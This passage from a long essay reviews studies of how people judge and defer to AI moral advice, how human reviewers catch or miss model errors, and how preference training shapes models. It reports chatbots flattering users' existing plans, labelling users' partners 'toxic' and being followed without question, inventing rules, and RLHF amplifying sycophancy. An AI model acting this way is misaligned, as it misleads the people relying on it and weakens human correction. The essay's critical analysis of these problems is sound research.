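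*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Nuance was the only measure that showed no significant difference. In the paper's other study, raters also preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary people, though by small margins.

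Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. Their own study, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. None of them knew who had written which reply.

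Some of the judges rated single replies on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. The others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's 57% of the time overall (59.6% among the online participants, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the students). Only the online participants showed a statistically significant preference. Just 11 experts compared the replies, and their answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so there is no good evidence that the experts preferred either source.

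Both studies measured how people perceived the advice, not its quality. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah thinks the model did well because it is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". An average view will usually be popular, but people sometimes need an adviser who disagrees with most of them.

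In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare GPT-4's moral evaluations with university students', and the adults rated GPT-4's more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to writing style.

These studies are still relevant to correction because the raters resemble the people who would do the correcting. A user who finds a model's reply more convincing than a professional ethicist's is unlikely to overrule it, even if it is wrong.

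Reviewers can also be too hard on a reply because they know where it came from. In the main Wharton experiment, 642 people considered the same dilemmas under one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Share of choices that favoured AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources named | 46.8% |
| Both replies, with their sources hidden | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the others said which reply was more useful. The last two rows are easier to compare because the replies were identical, and naming the sources lowered the model's share by about seven points. A reviewer with the same prejudice would sometimes change a sound answer only because a machine wrote it.

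People did not prefer the model on every topic. In four dilemmas, the share of participants who preferred GPT-4 fell after they read the advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear directions in them, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

### Do models agree with doctors?

Another way to assess a model is to compare its verdicts with those of professionals. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, did this at the Mayo Clinic with 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy issues such as refusing treatment and confidentiality. Five physicians answered each case, and their majority answer became the standard for judging three models.

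| Model | Cases matching the physicians at first | Kappa | Cases matching after prompt changes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

At first, Gemini agreed with the physicians no more often than chance would predict. But the models agreed with one another (kappa 0.73) almost as much as the physicians agreed among themselves (0.77), so the models' answers weren't random. They were largely consistent with one another and different from the physicians' answers.

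The later figures are weak evidence of good judgement. Mugu and colleagues kept revising the prompts until they could bring no more answers into line with the physicians' majority, and then measured agreement on the same 44 cases. Testing new cases would have shown whether the models had become better at medical ethics or the prompts had only been fitted to these questions. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models' answers match the majority view of five physicians, who could be wrong.

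In at least one case, the physicians' view was plainly better. Rachel, aged nine, breaks her elbow at school, and a teacher takes her to hospital. She needs surgery, but not urgently. Gemini answered that the surgeon could go ahead, giving only reasons about Rachel's medical interests. When a new version of the question mentioned "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini answered no, because a parent or guardian had to consent. It could apply the rule about consent but did not identify it as relevant until the question mentioned consent. ChatGPT wrote the new version, so a model could find the missing point, but only after a person had asked it to improve the question.

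### When the relevant facts are buried

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments. The second, described earlier, used cases with irrelevant details. In the first, six models and members of the public answered the same five questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people then compared pairs of these answers.

The researchers converted these choices into a score β for each model, with the public's answers fixed at zero. The probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the public's is

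P = 1/(1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers based 12 new cases on unpublished narratives and removed morally loaded language from them. The models lost most of their advantage:

| Task | Published cases | New cases with buried features |
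|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant features | Four models better than the public | Three models worse |
| Weigh them | Three better | Two worse |
| Explain why each matters | One better | No significant difference |
| Reach an overall judgement | One better | No significant difference |
| Identify missing information | Four better | One better |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for identifying relevant features, at −0.35, so raters would choose its answer over the public's about 41% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equal. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public. The models that missed features were no worse than people at explaining or combining the ones they found.

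The models may have seen the published cases in training, whereas the new ones were unfamiliar as well as messy, so the experiments can't show how much of the decline the irrelevant details caused. The comparison was also demanding, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each case. The scores still depend on the raters' opinions. Splitting the judgement into five questions makes it harder for one pleasing quality to determine the whole score, but Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters.

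The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, which scored no better than the public's on any task. This gives some reason to doubt that hiring an ethicist would solve the problem. But the raters were laypeople, who may not recognise a better answer, so the result doesn't prove that training in ethics is useless.

### When one word changes the moral question

A good moral judge also notices when a small change in wording alters what someone did. In the invariance tests described earlier, the verdict should stay the same. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made the opposite kind of change. They edited 30 short scenarios so that most of the words stayed the same but the meaning changed, and 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4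 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. The table gives three examples, with GPT-4o-mini's ratings:

| Original act and edited version | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
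| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Even the ratings from Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25 points. The correlation between people's ratings and the models' fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the edited ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99, even though the acts had changed.

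Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similar text more than to similar meaning. That fits these results, but the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, none of which reasons before answering. A newer model might well take the hungry children into account. Some of the edits were also absurd, including one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito.

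Even on ordinary scenarios, a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's without matching them closely. If a model rated every act exactly one point more harshly than people did, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' ratings correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of 60 situations.

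### What newer tests of reasoning add

Zhu and Lazar make the strongest recent case for the models. Their corrections to *MOREBENCH* raised the models' scores. They also argue that the benchmark compares different tasks, because philosophers wrote checklists of everything a good answer should cover while the models wrote ordinary answers. So Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists too.

In a sample of 100 cases, checklists written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, while their ordinary answers covered 68–72%. The models could evidently list considerations that they left out of their advice. The manager might therefore learn more by asking "What should I take into account?" than by asking "Should I report him?"

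The checklist from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, so this measure, like the revised scores, barely separates small models from large ones.

Zhu and Lazar then counted the points that only one side had included, in 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers. Summed over 11 models, the models made 5,748 points that the philosophers didn't, and the philosophers made 2,542 that the models didn't. But the largest group of the models' extra points (2,559) concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own (917 to 878). They also more often added effects on careers, money or reputation (152 to 85) and on institutions or the public (198 to 135). In the expenses case, such effects would include what happens to a sick child when the father loses his job.

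This is good evidence that models can list moral considerations about as well as philosophers when someone has already written up the case, but weaker evidence about how well they weigh them. No people wrote the ordinary kind of answer for comparison, so, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, nobody knows how a person would have scored.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares models with people by scoring the alternatives they suggest to the two options in a dilemma. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on 14 criteria drawn from theories of duty, consequences and virtue. People averaged 74.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83.1, Qwen 3.5 122B 84.4 and GPT-5 89.2. The models' lead was smallest on consequences, where Claude scored 77.1 and people 73.8. A high score doesn't mean the alternative is available. For example, a model might suggest paying for someone's medical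 treatment from a company's hardship fund, which would satisfy nearly every moral theory even if the company had no such fund.

Models look weaker on tests that examine the steps of an argument. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested models with downloadable weights on a two-part task. A model had to turn an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a rule for the situation, then use that rule to judge the consequences of each possible action. Results varied considerably between models. The main weakness was in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation or rule instead of deducing a conclusion from fixed premises.

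People may also be more coherent than models in how they rank wrongs. Wasson and colleagues found that few models had a stable ranking, and they cite earlier research in which people's moral choices did fit a stable ranking. But researchers have to pool a person's repeated choices to estimate their preferences, and pooling can hide inconsistency, as it did with the models.

None of these tests covers the flagship models of December 2026. Those models may be better at noticing what matters in a messy case, but showing this would require tests on messy cases, not just higher scores on tidy ones.

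### Who should win when they disagree?

Suppose a set of yes-or-no moral questions has right answers, and that the model gets 90% of them right and a reviewer 80%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, with the model right on 18% (0.9 × 0.2) and the reviewer right on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). A reviewer who always overrules the model when they disagree is therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. The share of right answers falls from 90% to 80%, even though the reviewer is a good judge by most standards.

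People's preference for GPT-4o over a columnist undermines the assumption that the human must be the 90% judge, though it doesn't establish that the model is. If the manager has told the chatbot everything relevant and just feels differently about the case, being human is not a good enough reason to overrule the reply. The manager should at least find out which consideration the two weigh differently.

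Suppose, however, that the manager knows the finance director told the colleague he could claim the medical costs, and the model wasn't given this information. The manager would then be right to overrule the advice. The model's 90% success rate would be irrelevant, because it came from questions where the model had the necessary facts.

Typing the missing fact into the chat and asking again is often the manager's best option. But the manager first has to realise that the fact matters, and pasting in every email about the expenses would create the kind of clutter in which some models missed relevant features. Gemini already had the information that Rachel was nine and had arrived with a teacher, but the question had to supply the reason those facts mattered.

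People and models could therefore divide the work. The model could list considerations, including ones an angry or loyal manager would rather ignore, and the manager could check which of them apply and what the list leaves out. Galatolo and colleagues favour a similar role for AI, in which it gives a person reasons to help them deliberate instead of deciding for them. Such an assistant could be useful without being certain of the right answer. The results on checklists and buried features make this division plausible, but those experiments tested people and models separately, so they can't show whether the two would decide better together.

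The same results suggest that an organisation should choose a reviewer who knows the facts of a case. In the expenses case, a human resources officer could add more than a moral philosopher who has only the manager's summary, if the officer knows the colleague's record, what the finance director approved and whether there is a hardship fund.

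## Do users and reviewers catch bad moral advice?

Dividing the work this way assumes that the manager can still weigh the considerations after reading a fluent assessment of them. Researchers have tested this by giving people arbitrary, unexplained or absurd advice and measuring how much their judgements changed.

### Opposite advice from one chatbot

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used an early version of ChatGPT as a source of arbitrary advice. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, wording the question several ways and starting a new conversation each time. Some replies argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

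They then gave each participant one of these replies and a trolley problem, either the original version with a switch or the one that involves pushing a stranger off a bridge. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 Americans who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

The advice changed people's judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, most people approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for it, and most disapproved after reading one against it. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference.

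When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. That figure could be accurate by itself, since the advice may have changed only one judgement in five, but a comparison between groups suggests that participants underestimated its influence. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if people could subtract its influence, both groups should have reported much the same judgements for the imaginary case without advice. Instead, the reports still differed in the direction of the advice, in both dilemmas and for both advisers. Only 67% of participants thought that the others would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

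Leaving out the people who misremembered the advice may have inflated the effect, since those who remembered it had probably given it more attention. A changed judgement also isn't necessarily a mistake, because people should change their minds when given a good argument.

### Taking the argument away

The same researchers therefore tested whether the arguments were responsible. *Justification optional* reports their 2023 experiment with 1,269 people, which used the bridge version. Some participants read a recommendation with an argument, and others read the recommendation alone. The advice again influenced people's judgements, but they were no more likely to accept it when it came with an argument.

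These results count against two common safeguards. One is to tell users that their adviser is a machine, as the EU's transparency duties require, in the hope that they will treat its advice with more caution. In these experiments, the advice swayed people about as much whether or not they knew it came from a machine. The other is to have the model state its reasons, so that users can reject a verdict if the reasons are poor. But if advice without reasons sways people just as much, they probably weren't relying on the reasons to judge it.

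Advice from humans had similar effects, whether or not it included arguments, so people don't seem especially susceptible to advice from machines. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice from anyone gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. But a chatbot can provide it at any hour, on any subject, to hundreds of millions of people.

Reasons may matter more than the bridge dilemma suggests. Its description already contains the main consideration on each side, five lives against the killing of one man, so a short argument adds little. Everyday questions leave more room for an adviser to point out something new.

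### Deferring to advice or being convinced by it

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday questions in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then discover you could get $300 online. The researchers wanted to distinguish deferring, which means changing your view because the adviser recommended it, from responding to reasons, which means changing it because you examined the argument and found it convincing. Responding to reasons might also give people the moral understanding that Hills thinks deference leaves out.

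In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read short pieces of advice and marked their view on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot, but his advice had no greater effect on their answers.

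In the second experiment, some participants had good reason to distrust the advice they received. All 490 participants answered a dilemma and then put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 for the useful version.

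AdviceAI then appeared to advise them on the dilemma they had already answered, in the same words for both groups. People moved towards the recommendation about as much whether they had met the useful chatbot or the useless one. After that one sensible reply, the average rating of the useless chatbot rose to around zero. Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. These participants used the chatbot's track record to rate it, but the record seems to have had little influence on whether they took its advice.

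In the third experiment, the adviser was always useful at first and then recommended the selfish option, but its reasons varied. One group of the 663 participants read plausible reasons. Another read only the recommendation, followed by a restatement of the dilemma. The third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. People who read no reasons moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points in the opposite direction.

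People evidently do some checking. Landes and colleagues think users ask whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. Users who check this way would catch a claim that laptops are sentient, but they wouldn't catch the made-up section 4.2, because it looks just like a real rule.

The effects were modest. Among people who read plausible reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 to 50, still on the altruistic side. The researchers had not predicted the backfire, and they treat it cautiously. The advice without reasons also gave people something of a reason, because the restated dilemma reminded them that they could get $300 for the laptop.

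People given plausible reasons reported more rethinking than people given none, but they had not changed their answers significantly more. Asking reviewers how carefully they thought may therefore be an unreliable way to audit them.

### Does distrust of machines protect people?

Other studies have also found that the source of moral advice matters little. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies in which advice from AI and from people had comparable effects. When the two advisers disagreed, participants relied on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports similar results from two studies with 1,925 people. People who worry more about making a wrong decision were easier to influence, but this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

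Advice doesn't change every decision. Ikeda found that it failed to sway some decisions, including those based on negative emotions. In Wolff's first study, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone, advice to respect a moral rule reliably changed choices, but advice to sacrifice one person for the greater good had little effect. In Krügel and colleagues' first experiment, however, advice reversed the majority view on pushing the stranger, so the size of the effect must depend on the dilemma, the wording of the advice or the people.

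Evidence that people distrust models' moral answers is better when researchers ask whether they agree with an answer than when they measure whether it changes their own. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read answers to dilemmas by people and by two models of the GPT-3.5 family, and guessed who had written each one. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set of answers and 71% for the newer one's. Across both sets, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whatever the true source. But in the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge, they agreed more with answers the models had actually written than with people's.

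Prejudice against machines could explain this, or people may assume that a person wrote the answers they already like. Either way, this kind of distrust doesn't help people tell bad advice from sound advice.

### How long does the influence last?

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's influence on people's moral judgments lasts after the chat ends, since a brief influence would do limited harm. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

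The researchers measured people's moral inclinations with a method called process dissociation. Half of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that brings about a better outcome overall, and half describe one that doesn't. The usual form of the method assumes that people reject a harmful act because of its consequences with probability U and, when consequences don't decide the matter, because of a rule against harm with probability D. This gives two equations:

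P(reject harm with a worse outcome) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm with a better outcome) = (1 − U) × D

U is the share of harms a person rejects when the outcome is worse, minus the share they reject when the outcome is better. Someone who rejects 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second has a U of 0.5, and D is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These two scores can show whether a person has become more concerned with consequences or less concerned with rules, which a simple count of approvals can't.

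Each version of the model raised participants' scores for the moral concern it argued for and left their other score largely unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their concern for rules and 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but the later test used the same dilemmas that participants had discussed, so some may simply have remembered their conclusions.

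The second study partly addresses this by asking 274 Americans about 11 proposed policies they had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination and firearm restrictions. Talking to the rule-based model strengthened people's concern for rules, and that concern went with a lower intention to vote for each of the 11 policies. The consequence-based model had no such indirect effect on any policy. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of voting intentions would be, because the researchers randomly assigned people to models but couldn't randomly assign the moral inclinations that supposedly linked the models to those intentions.

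Commercial chatbots don't usually argue for one moral theory through 20 dilemmas in a row. But if a chatbot's moral advice is consistently biased in one direction, users may carry some of that bias into decisions they make without the chatbot, where no reviewer will look for it.

### Users who ask for a moral ruling

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people hand over their moral judgement in ordinary life, which experiments can't show. It covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the relevant conversations on several scales from none to severe. On the value-judgement scale, a conversation was moderate if the user regularly treated the model as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically outsourced moral judgement to it.

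Severe cases, in which someone systematically outsources their moral judgement, were rare. They occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, and were less common than severe cases of the model encouraging false beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. That implies between 10,000 and 76,000 severe cases of outsourced moral judgement per 100 million conversations. Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of users forming false beliefs or handing over value judgements or actions to the model.

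In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked Claude whether they were wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and the users accepted its verdicts without reasoning of their own. Users rarely pushed back in the 7,883 moderate and severe cases that Sharma and colleagues examined more closely. This is partly a selection effect, because a user who argued with the model would be less likely to count as having handed over their judgement.

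The ratings are also less precise than their reported accuracy suggests. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. They could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same chat, so they may have missed cases. Some users did catch bad advice after acting on it. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. For example, some sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me".

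Users' ratings won't reliably expose the problem either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

### A donation that advice did not change

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision live with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and a control group decided without advice. The analysis covers 572 people, including the human advisers.

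People rated the AI adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. But the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

These results can't rule out a moderate effect. The published figures are consistent with AI advice lowering the average donation by up to about £10, a third of the control group's average, or raising it by up to about £1. A Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect, and moderate evidence that AI and human advice had the same effect.

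ChatGPT apparently adapted to the user in conversation, which may explain why so little changed. It affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

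The result is therefore compatible with the earlier experiments, in which researchers chose the direction of the advice and people moved towards it. Here nobody fixed the direction, and the model mostly endorsed what people already had in mind. It rarely pressed participants to give everything away, so they had little pressure to resist. Real money may also have made people stick more firmly to their first choice, but testing that would require an adviser who argued against that choice.

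The two sets of results suggest different risks for the manager. A manager with no firm view may adopt one from a chatbot's arbitrary reply. If the manager already wants to keep quiet, a chatbot may agree and so leave in place a decision that needed changing.

### Do professionals do better?

One might expect a company lawyer or a hospital ethics committee to resist bad advice better than a member of the public would. The clearest experiments on automation bias among professionals come from medicine, where researchers can plant an error and count how many people catch it.

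*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
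|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. They did worse than the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier calculation, who caught 60% of flawed answers and still did more harm than good when the model was right 90% of the time.

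The gap between the columns doesn't measure automation bias alone. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column while the wrong ones lowered those in the second. The product was also imaginary, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a tool in continued hospital use. A lower rate could make reviewers less alert, though, because they would rarely find anything to correct.

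Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that separates the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they had been without any. Whether such a tool improves decisions overall therefore depends on how often it is right. Juniors and non-specialists, who most need protection from its errors, agree with wrong advice more often.

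*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training protects doctors from automation bias. In simulated breast-imaging cases, the odds of this bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels. The main analysis included only 20 residents, so the exact figure is unreliable.

Fluent text might be harder to resist than a number beside a mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible, but the research it covers has not tested it. Language models can mislead doctors, as image software can. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

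As well as following bad advice, reviewers can fail to use good advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* summarises an earlier trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model's help didn't significantly improve their performance, although the model alone did better. In a second trial, on choosing treatments, the model's help did improve physicians' decisions, but they still did no better than the model alone.

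Behaviour in a real clinic may be less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier trained to identify which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also didn't differ significantly between doctors with and without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also have looked alike if the chatbot had usually reached the same conclusions as doctors would have on their own, and the comparison doesn't show how doctors would have handled a serious error.

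Applying this to ethics committees, lawyers or officials takes some guesswork. Radiologists often learn later, from a biopsy, whether they were right, and can adjust how much they trust the software. People who review moral advice seldom get such feedback. But an ethics committee has more time for each case than a radiologist reading mammograms, and its members discuss cases together, so one who disagrees can persuade the others.

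### Making it easier to disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions that appeared to come from an AI when fixing them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

If approving a model's recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, reviewers have a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the case. An organisation could remove that reason by requiring the same short explanation for both. The manager's employer could also let a reviewer who thinks "I'd want to know whether he has done this before" send the case back with that question instead of approving or rejecting it.

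The effort of checking is harder to reduce. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. If that holds outside medicine, people will defer more on a contested verdict than on a cited rule, even though contested verdicts need human judgement most.

According to the same review, showing users the reasons behind a medical system's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Similarly, plausible reasons didn't make people more selective with the laptop.

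The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two possible remedies. One is to give users accurate expectations of how well a system performs, and the other is to counter mental shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. For moral advice, the expectations would have to be specific. The manager would know what to look for if warned that the chatbot often invents rules and tends to side with the person asking, but not if warned only that it makes mistakes, which is true of every chatbot. Even so, the participants who had watched AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance knew that it could be useless, and its next plausible reply still influenced them.

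Krügel and colleagues propose teaching people to ask a chatbot for arguments on the other side. They did not test this, but it would at least show users a competing recommendation. Helping people who have already seen an answer may be difficult in general. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew to be usually, but not always, correct. It concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is far from simple.

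### Does it help to judge first?

An obvious precaution is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. That way, the model's answer can't anchor their initial judgement, and they interpret the case for themselves.

Advice can still sway people who have already made their own judgment. In Wolff's fourth study, participants made a moral decision, received advice from an AI or a person, and then decided again. They stuck to their first decision much less often when the advice opposed it, especially on everyday questions. Landes and colleagues' participants also answered the dilemma before using AdviceAI, and their second answers differed from their first by an average of 18.5 points.

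But neither experiment compared these people with others who read the advice first, so the results don't show whether, or by how much, judging first reduced the advice's influence. Also, not every change of mind was a failure, since someone who reads a good objection ought to reconsider.

What matters is whether people change their minds more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Take the earlier example of a model that is right on 90% of questions and a reviewer who is right on 80%. Their disagreements consisted of 18% of questions where the model was right and 8% where the reviewer was. Let a be the share of disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the model's answer when the model is right, and b the share in which the reviewer switches when the model is wrong. The reviewer's final share of right answers is

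0.80 + 0.18 × a − 0.08 × b

A reviewer who switches to the model's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, ends up 85% accurate. That is better than the reviewer alone but worse than the model alone. A reviewer who switches in 80% of the disagreements where the model is right and 20% of those where it is wrong ends up 92.8% accurate, which is better than either alone.

A good reviewer accepts sound advice and rejects bad advice, but the experiments on moral advice suggest that people mainly reject obvious nonsense. An organisation can find out whether its own reviewers do better only if they record their answers before seeing the model's advice, because otherwise nobody knows which answers they changed. It could plant errors in some of the advice and count how often reviewers abandon a sound first answer, though this wouldn't work for contested verdicts.

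The record also helps the person who made it. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study misjudged what they would have thought without the advice, and a sentence written beforehand would have shown them. The manager could write "talk to him first, because of the child" before opening the chat, and afterwards note which fact or argument, if any, changed that view.

None of these experiments tested that last step, but it would show the manager what to check. If the manager's answer has changed to "report him this week" because of the five-day deadline, the manager knows to look up section 4.2 first. If the manager can't find a sentence in the reply that explains the change, the manager has probably deferred to the chatbot.

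## What does correction during training fix, and what does it introduce?

When a manager looks up the section 4.2 that a model cited and finds it doesn't exist, that corrects only one reply, whereas retraining the model can make invented rules rarer for everyone who uses it. But a mistake introduced in training also reaches every user, and users are unlikely to notice it.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

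Suppose the manager is leaning towards silence, and a rater has to choose between a reply that agrees and one that challenges the plan. In preference training, thousands of such choices teach a second model, called the reward model, to score replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of the usual method. The reward model learns scores, r, that fit the raters' choices as closely as possible on the assumption that

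P(raters prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

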